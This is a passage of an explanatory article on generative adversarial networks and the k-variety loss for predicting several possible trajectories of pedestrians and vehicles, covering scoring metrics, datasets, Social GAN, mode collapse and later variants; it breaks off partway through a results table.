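# Generative adversarial networks and the k-variety loss for predicting several possible trajectories of road users

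## Why does a predictor need several futures, and how is it scored?

Trajectory prediction forecasts where pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles will be over the next few seconds from where they have just been. In a self-driving vehicle, it comes between perception, which finds and tracks surrounding road users, and planning, which chooses the vehicle's path. Older methods used physics or hand-written rules. In research, neural networks that learn from recorded motion have largely replaced them, and *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (Finet, Da Silva Martins and colleagues, 2025) reports that these networks make clearly smaller errors on the standard pedestrian tests.

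The same past often allows more than one future, so a good forecast should include several. A generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other, can produce them. The generator turns the observed past and some random numbers into a predicted trajectory, and the discriminator learns to tell these predictions from recorded trajectories. *Social GAN* (Gupta, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) applied a GAN to pedestrians and introduced the variety loss, or k-variety loss, which trains the generator only on whichever of k predictions is closest to what the person actually did. Researchers have since used forms of this loss to predict the trajectories of vehicles.

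### The task

A trajectory is the sequence of positions of one road user over a few seconds. The model receives the positions up to now and predicts the ones that follow. In the usual pedestrian setting, positions are 0.4 seconds apart. The model receives 8 positions (3.2 seconds) and predicts the next 12 (4.8 seconds). Somebody walking at 1.4 metres per second covers just under 7 metres in those 4.8 seconds.

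Forecasts for vehicles are longer, commonly six or eight seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 110 metres in eight seconds, far enough to reach a junction, a red light or another car in its way. The models therefore usually also receive a map of the lanes and crossings, and the recent motion of all nearby road users. The observed past can be very short. In the *Motion Prediction* challenge, a public competition run by the self-driving company Waymo, the model receives one second of history and must predict the next eight.

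Assuming that road users will keep their current speed and direction gives poor predictions. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, tried this on vehicles over eight seconds and were off by 11 metres on average. The figure overstates the error in ordinary traffic because they deliberately favoured road users who turn or change speed, but those are the road users for which a vehicle needs a predictor.

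### Why a single prediction ends up in the middle

Suppose a pedestrian is walking straight at a lamp post. She will pass it one metre to the left or one metre to the right, each with probability one half, and nothing in her past positions gives away which. The model has to output one number, *a*, her sideways position as she draws level with the post. Left is −1, right is +1, and the post stands at 0. Training with a squared-error loss means looking for the *a* that makes the expected error smallest:

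$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a+1)^2 = a^2 + 1$$

The expected error is smallest at *a* = 0, where the predicted path runs into the post. Predicting either side gives an expected error of 2, which is twice as large. More data will not help, because the best single output under squared error is always the mean of the futures that can follow a given past, even when, as here, nobody walks there.

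Using plain distance instead of squared distance only partly helps. Suppose pedestrians pass a post at 0 by walking one metre to its left (−1) or right (+1). If both sides are equally likely, every position from −1 to +1 has the same expected distance of one metre, including the post itself. If 60 percent pass on the right, minimizing squared error gives a prediction of 0.2, which is still close enough to the post for a collision. Minimizing plain distance gives +1, a path that people do take, but the forecast omits the 40 percent who go left.

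Gupta and colleagues saw this in earlier models, which tended to learn what they call the "average behavior". A predictor with two outputs can avoid this by placing one on each side of the post, but it is hard to train it to do so and to score it fairly when it does.

### Modes, coverage, and more than one road user

A mode is a distinct kind of future. For a car approaching a crossroads, turning left, turning right and driving straight on are three modes. Left turns at 20 km/h and 25 km/h belong to the same mode. How finely to divide futures into modes is partly a matter of judgement. Ettinger and colleagues sort recorded paths into eight shapes, including straight, left, U-turn and stationary. Giving way to another car and going first can both count as "straight", although they are different futures for the other driver.

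A situation is multimodal if the same observed past has several modes. (In this field, "multimodal" can also describe data from several kinds of sensor.) Coverage is the extent to which a set of predictions includes every mode that could occur. Six predictions in which the car goes straight across the junction at slightly different speeds have poor coverage, however accurate they are when the car goes straight. Three predictions, one for each direction, cover all the directions.

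A predictor can forecast several road users separately, which is called marginal prediction, or together as one consistent scene, which is called joint prediction. *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes a marginal forecast for two road users as a product *p*(*s*₁)*p*(*s*₂), where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their future trajectories, and a joint forecast as a single distribution *p*(*s*₁, *s*₂). A marginal predictor may still use the past motion of both road users, but it leaves out how their futures depend on each other.

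Weng, Hoshino and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Metrics Matter*, illustrate the difference between marginal and joint forecasts with a car merging into a busy road. The cars already on the road slow down if it merges and keep their speed if it waits. If each outcome has a probability of one half, the correct marginal forecasts are that the merging car goes half the time and that a car already on the road slows down half the time. Multiplying these forecasts gives a probability of one quarter to the case in which the first car merges and the second doesn't slow down, a crash that the joint distribution rules out.

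### The data, and the one future in each scene

Most of the evidence in the field rests on a handful of public datasets.

ETH/UCY is a pair of pedestrian datasets, filmed outdoors from elevated cameras and used as a single benchmark. Finet and colleagues count 2,206 pedestrians in it, while Gupta and colleagues count 1,536. Researchers usually train a model on four of its five sets of recordings and test it on the fifth. The recordings total less than an hour, but according to Finet and colleagues, ETH/UCY was still the most cited pedestrian dataset between 2020 and 2025.

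For *nuScenes*, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) drove two cars through Boston and Singapore, so the data include both right-hand and left-hand traffic. They then picked 1,000 interesting 20-second scenes by hand. In *nuScenes Revisited*, Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025) write that detailed maps made the dataset stand out for motion forecasting at the time.

Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) built the *Argoverse 2* dataset to focus on unusual tracks because "much of driving is boring." They took logs from a self-driving fleet in six American cities and scored each track for how unusual it was, based on the type of road user, its motion, the map, the people around it and its relation to the recording vehicle. The dataset contains 250,000 scenarios of 11 seconds, each with one high-scoring road user as the main target.

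To build the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, Ettinger and colleagues similarly searched far more driving data for merges, lane changes, unprotected turns and encounters with pedestrians or cyclists, and kept over 100,000 segments of 20 seconds. They also marked the pairs of road users that interact, which makes the dataset suitable for testing joint prediction. Cutting the segments into overlapping nine-second windows yields 1.1 million examples, according to *MotionLM* (2023), a paper on a later predictor.

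| Dataset | Road users to predict | Seconds observed / predicted | Positions per second | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH/UCY | pedestrians | 3.2 / 4.8 | 2.5 | 54.5 minutes |
| nuScenes | vehicles | 2 / 6 | 2 | 5.5 hours |
| Argoverse 2 | vehicles, buses, motorcyclists, cyclists, pedestrians | 5 / 6 | 10 | 763 hours |
| Waymo Open Motion | vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians | 1 / 8 | 10 | 574 hours |

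Each recorded scene shows only one of its possible futures, however much is filmed. If a pedestrian went left, the recording doesn't show whether she could just as well have gone right. A model can learn that both are possible only by pooling scenes, because in another scene someone with a similar past went right. If the model then predicts "right" for the pedestrian who went left, an ordinary comparison with the recording counts a sensible prediction as a mistake.

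Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *The Garden of Forking Paths*, tried to get around this with a simulator. They rebuilt seven filmed locations in it, replayed the recorded motion and chose 127 pedestrians who could plausibly have gone to more than one place. Human annotators watched the first five seconds and then steered the pedestrian to a given destination, within 10.4 seconds and without colliding with anyone. This produced 750 trajectories, an average of 5.9 futures for each pedestrian. For vehicles, *Multiple Future Prediction Leveraging Synthetic Trajectories* (2020) generates both the roads and several possible continuations by computer. Such data can show whether a model finds the alternatives. They are less reliable for judging how often real people take each one, since Liang and colleagues set the destinations themselves.

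### How the scores work

A real recording shows only one future, but the scoring rule should not penalize a model for predicting others as well. The standard solution is to let the model make k predictions and score only the one closest to the recorded future.

Write $y_t$ for the recorded position at future step $t$, $\hat y_t$ for the predicted one, and $T$ for the number of steps. For a single prediction, the average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance over all steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

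$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_t - y_t\rVert \qquad\qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat y_T - y_T\rVert$$

For k predictions, numbered $j = 1$ to $k$, the best-of-k versions take the minimum:

$$\text{minADE}_k = \min_{j}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y^{(j)}_t - y_t\rVert \qquad\qquad \text{minFDE}_k = \min_{j}\ \lVert \hat y^{(j)}_T - y_T\rVert$$

The miss rate is the share of test cases in which even the closest prediction ends too far from the recorded end point. In Argoverse 2 the limit is 2 metres:

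$$\text{miss rate}_k = \frac{\text{number of cases with } \text{minFDE}_k > 2\text{ m}}{\text{number of cases}}$$

For example, suppose a car drives straight for three seconds, and its position is recorded once a second as (4, 0), (8, 0) and (12, 0), in metres. The model makes three predictions.

| Prediction | Positions | Distances from the recording | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: straight on, then brakes | (4, 0), (8, 0), (9, 0) | 0, 0, 3 | 1 | 3 |
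| B: swerves and comes back | (4, 2), (8, 3), (12, 1) | 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C: turns left | (4, 0), (5, 4), (6, 8) | 0, 5, 10 | 5 | 10 |

Here A gives a minADE₃ of 1 metre, and B gives a minFDE₃ of 1 metre. The case is not a miss, because B ends within 2 metres of the truth. Without B it would be a miss, because A stops 3 metres short. The rule is designed not to penalise the left turn, but it would not penalise a path through a wall either.

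Papers define the best prediction in different ways. The formula above, which Waymo also uses, picks the prediction with the smallest average error. Shi and colleagues instead describe the best prediction as the one with the smallest error at the end point. By that definition, B is the best, and minADE₃ is 2 metres instead of 1. Anyone comparing scores from different papers has to check which definition each one uses.

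The number of predictions matters even more. Pedestrian studies usually allow 20 predictions, and vehicle benchmarks allow 6. The winning entry in the 2022 Argoverse 2 competition had a final error of 4.61 metres when judged on one prediction and 1.36 metres on the best of six, and its miss rate fell from 60 to 19 percent. Wilson and colleagues attribute the poor single-prediction scores of their own test models to the many junctions in the data, where a road user could go several ways. That fits the lamp post example, though extra guesses of any kind would produce some of the improvement.

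A fixed limit of 2 metres is also rather crude, since it treats a prediction that puts a car in the wrong lane the same as one that puts it slightly too far ahead. Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* challenge therefore sets separate limits for error to the side and error along the direction of travel. For road users that start out faster than 11 metres per second, these are 1 metre and 2 metres after three seconds, and 3 metres and 6 metres after eight seconds. The limits shrink for slower road users, down to half for those starting below 1.4 metres per second, roughly walking pace.

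Joint prediction needs its own version of the scores. For $N$ road users, the marginal score chooses the best prediction for each one separately and then averages. The joint score averages over the road users within each predicted scene first, and only then chooses the best scene:

$$\text{marginal: } \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\min_{j}\ \text{ADE}^{(j)}_n \qquad\qquad \text{joint: } \min_{j}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\text{ADE}^{(j)}_n$$

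In the merging example, suppose a model predicts two whole scenes. In the first, the merging car's path is exactly right and the other car's is off by 4 metres on average. In the second, the errors are reversed. The marginal score is 0 because it uses each car's best prediction from either scene. The joint score is 2 metres because it averages both cars' errors within a single scene. When Weng and colleagues calculated joint errors for existing pedestrian predictors, with 20 predictions each, these were often about twice the marginal errors that researchers had been reporting.

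## How does a GAN generate different futures for the same road user?

A GAN produces several futures for one road user by running its generator several times on the same observed past, changing only the random noise *z* between runs. The noise usually comes from a normal distribution, and drawing it 20 times gives the 20 predictions that pedestrian benchmarks allow. The generator has to learn during training to turn different noise into usefully different trajectories, and this has proved difficult.

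### The objective

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set up training as a game between two networks, which they compare to counterfeiters and police. For recorded examples *y* and noise *z*, the game is

$$\min_G\max_D\ V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\log D(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

Here *G* is the generator, *D* is the discriminator, and *D*(*y*) is the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that *y* is a recording. The log *D*(*y*) term is an average over recordings and is highest when the discriminator scores them near 1. The log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))) term is an average over generated examples and is highest when the discriminator scores them near 0. Training the discriminator raises the sum of the two terms, while training the generator lowers it, which the generator can do only by producing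 examples that score higher.

The discriminator adjusts its weights using a batch of recordings and a batch of generated examples, then the generator adjusts its own, and the two keep alternating. Because the discriminator is differentiable, the gradient of its score shows which way to move each predicted position to make the whole path score higher. Early in training, the generated examples are so easy to recognise that log(1 − *D*) is almost flat and provides little gradient for training the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest maximising log *D*(*G*(*z*)) instead, which has the same fixed point but much steeper gradients at the start.

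The generator described so far would produce a plausible trajectory, but not one for a particular road user. A predictor has to continue a given past *x*, so both networks receive *x* as an extra input and become *G*(*x*, *z*) and *D*(*x*, *y*). The discriminator then scores how well a future *y* fits the past *x*. For example, a sprint may be realistic in itself but unlikely for somebody who has been standing at a kerb.

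Unlike the distance to the recorded trajectory, this score can be good for a prediction that goes left even if the pedestrian went right, as long as other people with a similar past trajectory went left.

### The ideal result, and why training seldom reaches it

For any fixed generator there is a best discriminator. Let $p_{\text{data}}(y)$ be the probability of a trajectory in the data and $p_g(y)$ its probability among the generator's outputs. At each *y*, the discriminator has to maximise $p_{\text{data}}\log D+p_g\log(1-D)$, and the maximum is at

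$$D^*(y)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{p_{\text{data}}(y)+p_g(y)}$$

Goodfellow and colleagues substituted the optimal discriminator into the objective and obtained −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the data distribution and the generator's distribution. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. The best possible generator therefore reproduces the data distribution exactly, with every mode at its true frequency, and the best discriminator against it outputs ½ everywhere.

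The table compares the adversarial loss with a distance loss for the pedestrian at the lamp post, who passes one metre to the left or right with equal probability. The table assumes that each generator faces the best possible discriminator. Lower values are better for both losses.

| Generator's prediction | Discriminator's scores | GAN objective | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| always the post | post 0, left 1, right 1 | 0 | 1 |
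| always right | left 1, right ⅓ | −0.95 | 2 |
| left half the time, right half the time | left ½, right ½ | −1.39 | 2 |

Squared error favours the path into the post, which has the worst value under the GAN objective.

The proof assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum after every change to the generator, and that training can adjust the generator's distribution directly. Real training meets neither condition. It adjusts the weights of a network of limited size, and Goodfellow and colleagues took only one discriminator step for each generator step, because training the discriminator to completion every time would take too much computation and would overfit a finite dataset. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that each network's update may undo the other's progress, so that the pair oscillates without settling. At that time there was no theoretical argument for or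 against convergence when both networks are deep.

Another difficulty is that the training set contains only one recorded future for each past. If no two pasts are exactly alike, a generator can match the training data perfectly by ignoring the noise and reproducing the recorded futures.

### Social GAN, step by step

Gupta and colleagues built their pedestrian predictor from LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a sequence one element at a time and keep a memory of earlier elements. A prediction takes four steps, and training adds a fifth.

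1. **Encoder.** A small layer turns each observed position into a vector of 16 numbers, and an LSTM reads the eight vectors in order. Its final memory state, also 16 numbers, summarises how the person has been moving. The same LSTM weights serve everyone in the scene.
2. **Pooling.** The encoder receives no information about other people. For each person, a pooling module therefore takes the relative positions and memory states of the others, passes them one by one through a small network, and keeps the largest value of each component. The result has a fixed length however many people there are, and it includes people far away.
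3. **Noise.** Another small network merges the person's own summary with the pooled vector. The model appends *z* to the result, and this becomes the starting state of the decoder.
4. **Decoder.** A second LSTM outputs the 12 future positions one after another, and each position feeds into the next step.
5. **Discriminator.** A separate LSTM reads all 20 positions, the eight observed ones followed by either the recorded or the predicted 12. A small network converts its last state into a score for the whole trajectory.

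Some of these choices address problems in an earlier predictor, Social LSTM. That model output the parameters of a Gaussian distribution and sampled each position from it, but gradients cannot pass back through ordinary sampling. Social GAN outputs coordinates directly, so gradients can pass from the discriminator's score to the generator's weights. Social LSTM also pooled at every time step, using a grid around each person. Gupta and colleagues made prediction about 16 times faster by supplying the pooled information only once. Finet and colleagues point out that everyone in a scene shares the same noise, so one draw gives one joint prediction for the whole group.

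Gupta and colleagues trained the generator with both the adversarial loss and an L2 loss, which measures the distance between the predicted and recorded trajectories. The predictions still tended towards the average, and the outputs "were not very sensitive to changes in noise".

The L2 loss probably explains why the generator ignores the noise. In the lamp post table, a generator that goes left and right at the correct rates has twice the expected squared error of one that always hits the post, because half of its predictions for each side are compared with a recording of the other side. More generally, any spread that the noise adds to the predictions increases the expected squared error, so the L2 loss trains the generator to ignore the noise, while the adversarial loss has the opposite effect. If the loss uses plain distance instead and both sides are equally likely, the two generators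 have the same expected error, so the loss still gives no reason to use the noise.

Gupta and colleagues added the k-variety loss, which penalizes only the closest of k predictions for its distance from the true path. In the finished model, moving the noise *z* in some directions turned the predicted path left or right, and moving it in others made the person walk faster or slower.

### How mode collapse happens

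In mode collapse, a generator's outputs may be perfectly realistic, but different noise values lead to the same output or to only some of the possible modes. This is a different problem from ignoring the noise and predicting the average. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of mode collapse in 2014, calling it "the Helvetica scenario". According to Goodfellow's tutorial, total collapse is rare and partial collapse is common.

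If the generator sends every pedestrian to the right of the lamp post, the best discriminator against it scores a right-hand path ⅓ and a left-hand path 1. If this discriminator is then held fixed while the generator is trained, the generator's best response is to send every pedestrian left, because its loss is an average over noise values and each noise value contributes least when it leads to the highest-scoring path. The discriminator then adapts, the scores swap, and the generator's best response is to send everyone right again. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* shows this cycle in an experiment by Metz and colleagues on artificial data with several separate clusters. The GAN generated one cluster at a time and moved to another whenever the discriminator learned to reject it.

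In the objective as written, the discriminator is fully optimized for each generator. If the order is reversed, the generator is fully optimized against a fixed discriminator and maps every noise input to the same output. Alternating gradient steps do not clearly enforce either order, and Goodfellow writes that they often behave like the reversed one.

Little keeps even a correct generator from drifting. When half of the noise samples produce trajectories to the left and half to the right, the discriminator gives both sides a score of ½. If the generator then drifts to 70 percent right, its loss stays the same until the discriminator adapts.

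Social GAN's discriminator also receives only one past and one future at a time. Since it can't compare several predictions for the same past, it can detect a lack of variety only indirectly, by learning over many scenes that right-hand paths are more common among predictions than among recordings. One remedy in Goodfellow's tutorial, minibatch features, lets the discriminator compare an example with a batch of others and detect when generated examples are too similar. Unrolled GANs instead update the generator against the discriminator as it would be several training steps later. Looking ahead ten steps or fewer noticeably reduced the loss of modes, although fully training the discriminator would take tens of thousands of steps.

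Goodfellow thought that mode collapse often limited GANs to tasks where a small number of acceptable outputs is enough, such as illustrating a caption. That isn't enough when forecasting for a self-driving vehicle, because the missing output may be the one in which the pedestrian steps into the road.

### What later GANs changed

Social GAN receives no information about walls, kerbs or grass. *SoPhie* (Sadeghian, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2018) added an image of the scene and used attention, a mechanism that learns how much weight to give each part of the input, to select the relevant ground and people. This helps to exclude impossible paths, but it does not make the generator use its noise. A year later, several of the same researchers wrote that both Social GAN and SoPhie learn "a single mode of behavior with high variance", meaning that the predictions scatter around one path instead of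 forming separate groups.

That criticism comes from Kosaraju, Sadeghian and colleagues (2019), in *Social-BiGAT*, who tied the noise to the output with an additional network, the latent encoder, which works backwards from a trajectory to the noise. Training runs this link in both directions:

- The generator turns noise into a trajectory, the encoder estimates the noise from the trajectory, and the loss penalises the difference. If the generator ignored the noise, the encoder could not recover it and the loss would stay high.
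- The encoder turns a recorded future into noise, and the generator has to rebuild that future from it. Another loss term keeps the encoded noise close to a normal distribution, so that random draws at test time resemble the noise used in training.

The second direction also removes much of the conflict with the L2 loss. The loss compares a recorded left-hand path with the prediction from the noise that encodes "left", so it no longer pulls right-hand predictions towards the middle.

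A reviewer of the Social-BiGAT paper noted that the model's scores depended less on the number of samples than its competitors' scores did, and took this as a sign that the high variance was gone (NeurIPS, 2019). This evidence is ambiguous, because extra samples also add little when they all look alike.

In *Social Ways* (2019), Amirian, Hayet and Pettré used a related method, an InfoGAN, whose generator receives a code alongside the noise and is trained to produce outputs from which another network can recover that code. On a small dataset designed to have separate modes, the InfoGAN preserved the modes better than the other GAN variants they tested. One of their tests classified each trajectory as real or generated according to its nearest neighbour, where an accuracy near 50 percent means that the two sets are hard to tell apart. The benefit was smaller on recorded pedestrians, where prediction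 accuracy improved only on the datasets with the most varied futures.

Neither method deals with another problem, which arises because the generator is a continuous function. If some noise values produce paths to the left of the lamp post and others produce paths to the right, some values in between must produce paths that run into it. Training can make these cases rare by making the transition steep, but a single generator fed with normally distributed noise cannot eliminate them. In *MG-GAN*, Dendorfer, Elflein and Leal-Taixé (2021) therefore used several generators, each specialising in one of the main modes, and a separate network that estimates from the person's motion and the scene how likely each generator is to apply. Switching between generators can change the prediction from left to right without producing the paths in between. In their tests, this significantly reduced the number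 of predictions outside the plausible paths.

Korbmacher and Tordeux, in *Review of Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods* (2021), still named difficult training and frequent mode collapse as the drawbacks of GANs.

### What the discriminator contributes

The argument for a discriminator is that it can penalise a bad prediction even when no recording shows the right one. However, it can penalise only faults that it has the information to detect. Whether two people collide depends on both of their paths, and Social GAN's discriminator has no module to model their interaction.

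Kothari and Alahi (2022) tested how much this matters in *Safety-compliant Generative Adversarial Networks for Human Trajectory Forecasting*. In their model, SGANv2, both the generator and the discriminator compute a summary of the surrounding people at every time step, past and future. The discriminator then processes the whole sequence with a transformer, a network that relates all time steps to each other directly. They compared SGANv2 with earlier designs on the synthetic part of TrajNet++, a benchmark of pedestrian interactions, and trained every model without the k-variety loss. Because the simulated pedestrians have known goals, Kothari and Alahi could also measure how far each pedestrian was from its goal at the end of the prediction.

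| Model | Interaction in the discriminator | Collisions | Distance to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated pedestrians | – | 0.0% | 8.6 m |
| Social GAN | none | 24.9% | 8.9 m |
| Social-BiGAT | once, at the end | 8.4% | 8.9 m |
| SGANv2 with an LSTM discriminator | at every step | 0.8% | 8.8 m |
| SGANv2 | at every step | 0.2% | 8.6 m |

The version with an LSTM discriminator avoided nearly all collisions, but some of its pedestrians did so by stopping. This is visible in the distance to the goal. Judged by collision rate alone, the model would have looked almost as good as the full SGANv2.

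These figures show that a discriminator can train a generator to avoid collisions when little else in the training discourages them, but they overstate its value in a complete predictor. With the k-variety loss restored, Social GAN had a collision rate of 2.8 percent on the synthetic data, while a model trained with only the k-variety loss and no discriminator had 2.4 percent. On the real recordings in TrajNet++, both models had a collision rate of 3.5 percent and the same distance errors. SGANv2's better discriminator reduced the collision rate there to 3.1 percent.

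Kothari and Alahi also compared versions of SGANv2 that differ in which networks have an interaction module. On the real recordings, the version without any module produced collisions in 9.6 percent of cases. Adding the module to the generator cut this to 3.9 percent, and adding it to the discriminator as well cut it to 3.1 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the generator information about other people.

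### Using the discriminator to correct predictions

GANs normally discard the discriminator after training. Kothari and Alahi kept it and used it to repair predictions in which the pedestrian collides with somebody. The weights of both networks stay fixed, and the predicted positions themselves move a little in the direction that raises the discriminator's score:

$$\hat y\ \leftarrow\ \hat y-\lambda\,\nabla_{\hat y}\,\tfrac12\big(D(x,\hat y)-1\big)^2$$

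SGANv2 uses the squared expression as the generator's loss, in place of the logarithms of the original objective. Each colliding prediction goes through five such steps with λ = 0.01. This raises the computing time from 22 to 77 milliseconds per scene on one graphics card, which is still fast enough for use in a vehicle.

Collisions fell by about 70 percent on the synthetic data, from 1.9 to 0.6 percent. On real data they fell by about 30 percent, from 3.1 to 2.3 percent on TrajNet++ and from an average of 4.1 to 2.8 percent over the five parts of ETH/UCY. Distance errors stayed the same to one decimal place. In UNIV, the part of ETH/UCY where nearly every model had its highest collision rate, 8.3 percent of predictions still ended in a collision. A collision check, not the discriminator, selects the predictions to repair, and the evaluation then counts collisions. Kothari and Alahi do not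 compare the method with simply rejecting those predictions and drawing new ones, so it is hard to say how much the discriminator's gradient contributes to the reduction.

Another test examined mode collapse on one scene from the Forking Paths simulator data, which has four main modes. Training with Social GAN's objective led to mode collapse. InfoGAN did better but missed some modes. SGANv2 covered all four, though inaccurately until the correction step moved more samples into the neglected modes. This is a visual comparison on a single scene, and SGANv2 needed a different training objective to cover all the modes.

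### Where GANs stand in 2025 and 2026

GANs are now mostly of historical interest in trajectory prediction. Finet and colleagues, who surveyed pedestrian prediction from 2020 to 2025, count them among the first generative models that succeeded at the task. They write that diffusion models, which turn noise into a trajectory through many small corrections, have "rapidly overtaken" the field. They also describe variational autoencoders, another family of generative models, as statistically more stable than GANs. The newest model in their section on GANs, DTGAN, dates from 2024, while their section on diffusion includes several from 2025.

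The later GANs in the survey mostly add information or constraints to the same basic design. DTGAN represents interactions with a graph, BR-GAN and SSA-GAN add geographical and social features, and other models include explicit rules for group cohesion and collision avoidance. The k-variety loss is the most widely reused part of Social GAN, and Kothari and Alahi's comparison shows that it also works without a discriminator.

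## What does the k-variety loss reward, and what does it leave unpunished?

For a road user with past *x* and recorded future *y*, the k-variety loss is the distance from *y* to the closest of k predictions:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{variety}}=\min_{j=1,\dots,k}\ \lVert y-G(x,z_j)\rVert_2$$

Each $z_j$ is a separate draw of the noise. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared distances at all predicted positions.

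### One training step

1. Draw k noise vectors from a normal distribution.
2. Run the generator on the same past with each of them, which gives k trajectories. In Social GAN only the decoder has to run k times, because the noise enters just before it.
3. Measure the distance from each trajectory to the recording.
4. Keep the smallest distance and drop the others.
5. Adjust the generator's weights to make that one distance smaller.

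If $j^*$ is the number of the closest prediction and θ stands for the generator's weights, the gradient for the last step is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal L_{\text{variety}}=\nabla_\theta\,\lVert y-G_\theta(x,z_{j^*})\rVert_2$$

The k-variety loss counts only the prediction closest to the true trajectory. The other k − 1 predictions may still change during training, because the same weights produce all k, but nothing in the loss determines where they go.

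Suppose the model draws three samples that lie 0.4, 2.0 and 6.0 metres from the recording. The k-variety loss is the smallest of these distances, 0.4. A loss that averages over the samples would be 2.8, and training would pull all three towards the recording. The k-variety loss would stay at 0.4 if the third sample changed so that the pedestrian walked into a wall, or if the second improved from 2.0 to 0.5 metres. Only a sample less than 0.4 metres from the recording can lower it.

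### Why hedging pays

Gupta and colleagues wanted a loss that encourages the network "to hedge its bets". The table gives the expected k-variety loss in metres for four generators in the lamp post example, where left and right are equally likely.

| Generator's predictions | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 6 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always the post | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| always right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
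| half left, half right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.000002 |
| a third left, a third right, a third into the post | 1 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.0003 |

All four generators have the same loss with one sample, but with two, the generator that uses both sides has half the loss of the one that always goes right, because it fails only when both samples are on the wrong side. This removes the conflict between the distance loss and the noise that made Social GAN's early predictions so similar.

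The generator in the last row, which sends every third pedestrian into the post, does slightly worse than the correct one because those samples use up draws that could have landed on the right side. At k = 20, the difference is a third of a millimetre, too small to have any practical effect on training. The loss does not penalise an implausible sample in the step where it occurs, and over many steps the penalty is very small if k is large.

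Any real penalty for such samples has to come from another part of the training, which in Social GAN is the discriminator. On ETH/UCY, the discriminator made little difference to collisions. In Kothari and Alahi's results, the collision rate averaged over the five parts was 4.8 percent for a model trained with the k-variety loss alone and 4.2 percent for Social GAN. The distance errors of the two models were almost identical.

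### Where the idea comes from

The rule predates its use in trajectory prediction. *Multiple Choice Learning* (Guzman-Rivera, Batra and Kohli, 2012) used it to train several predictors together. One task was to separate the foreground of a photograph from the background, for software that shows a user a few candidate cut-outs and lets them pick one. If the user will pick the best candidate, it makes sense to compute the loss from that candidate alone.

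The training alternates between two steps. It assigns each example to the predictor that currently handles it best, then retrains each predictor on its assigned examples. This resembles k-means clustering, in which points join the nearest cluster centre and each centre then moves to the middle of its points. In both methods, the result depends on the starting assignment.

Guzman-Rivera and colleagues also noted that the loss is "rather poorly conditioned", because one correct prediction brings it to zero "no matter what else is predicted". For one of their photographs, the best of six predictors mislabelled 2 percent of the pixels and the worst mislabelled 78 percent. A user would ignore the bad cut-out, but a self-driving vehicle has nobody to pick the right forecast for it, and it has to act before a recording can show which forecast was right.

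Fan, Su and Guibas (2016), in *A Point Set Generation Network for 3D Object Reconstruction*, extended the rule to a single network with random noise. Their network receives one photograph of an object and outputs its full shape as a set of points, including the back, which the photograph doesn't show. An ordinary distance loss would "nullify the randomness", and they regarded a discriminator for point sets as an open problem. They avoided both difficulties by taking the minimum over n outputs, which they named the Min-of-N loss. In their tests, n = 2 was enough to produce varied shapes. The outputs differed most where the photograph gave the least information, for example in the thickness of a penguin's body. Gupta and colleagues describe their variety loss as similar in structure to this one, and as new only in its use with GANs.

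Bhattacharyya, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Accurate and Diverse Sampling of Sequences based on a "Best of Many" Sample Objective*, arrived at almost the same rule from probability theory. They worked with a conditional variational autoencoder, a generative model with an additional network that is active only during training. This recognition network receives the recorded future and proposes noise values that should reproduce it. The standard training objective averages the log-probability of the recording over all the samples, so every sample has to fit it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues started from an objective that lets the samples share the work, and then approximated it by its largest term. For T samples, training maximises

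$$\max_{i}\ \log p(y\mid z_i,x)\;-\;\log T\;-\;D_{\text{KL}}$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of the proposed noise differs from the normal distribution used to draw noise at test time. In their model, the log-probability is the negative squared error, so the sample with the smallest error has the largest log-probability. The first term is therefore the k-variety loss with squared distance. The approximation removes the extra credit for having ten samples near the recording instead of one, which is partly why a model trained with this loss learns frequencies poorly.

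The objective was tested on the Stanford Drone dataset, which contains overhead videos of pedestrians and cyclists, using ten samples per training step. Compared with the standard objective, it reduced the error four seconds ahead from 5.06 to 4.62 pixels but increased the error one second ahead from 0.71 to 0.80. These errors are calculated from only the closest tenth of the samples, so they favour a model trained on its closest sample. The negative log-likelihood, which takes all samples into account, improved only slightly, from 127.5 to 126.7.

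Another experiment by Bhattacharyya and colleagues is relevant to Social GAN's simpler design, which draws noise directly from the normal distribution. Given only the first stroke of handwritten digits, a model trained with an earlier multi-sample objective that also draws noise directly fitted the data slightly worse than one trained with the standard objective. A model trained with best-of-many sampling through the recognition network fitted slightly better than the standard one. The researchers attribute the difference to the erratic weight updates that direct sampling causes.

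### What Social GAN gained

Gupta and colleagues tested the loss by training Social GAN with and without it. The errors below are for 4.8-second forecasts, averaged over the five parts of ETH/UCY. With one training sample, the minimum is just that sample's error, so the first two rows effectively show a model without the k-variety loss.

| Samples in training | Samples in testing | Average error (ADE) | Final error (FDE) |
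|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.74 m | 1.54 m |
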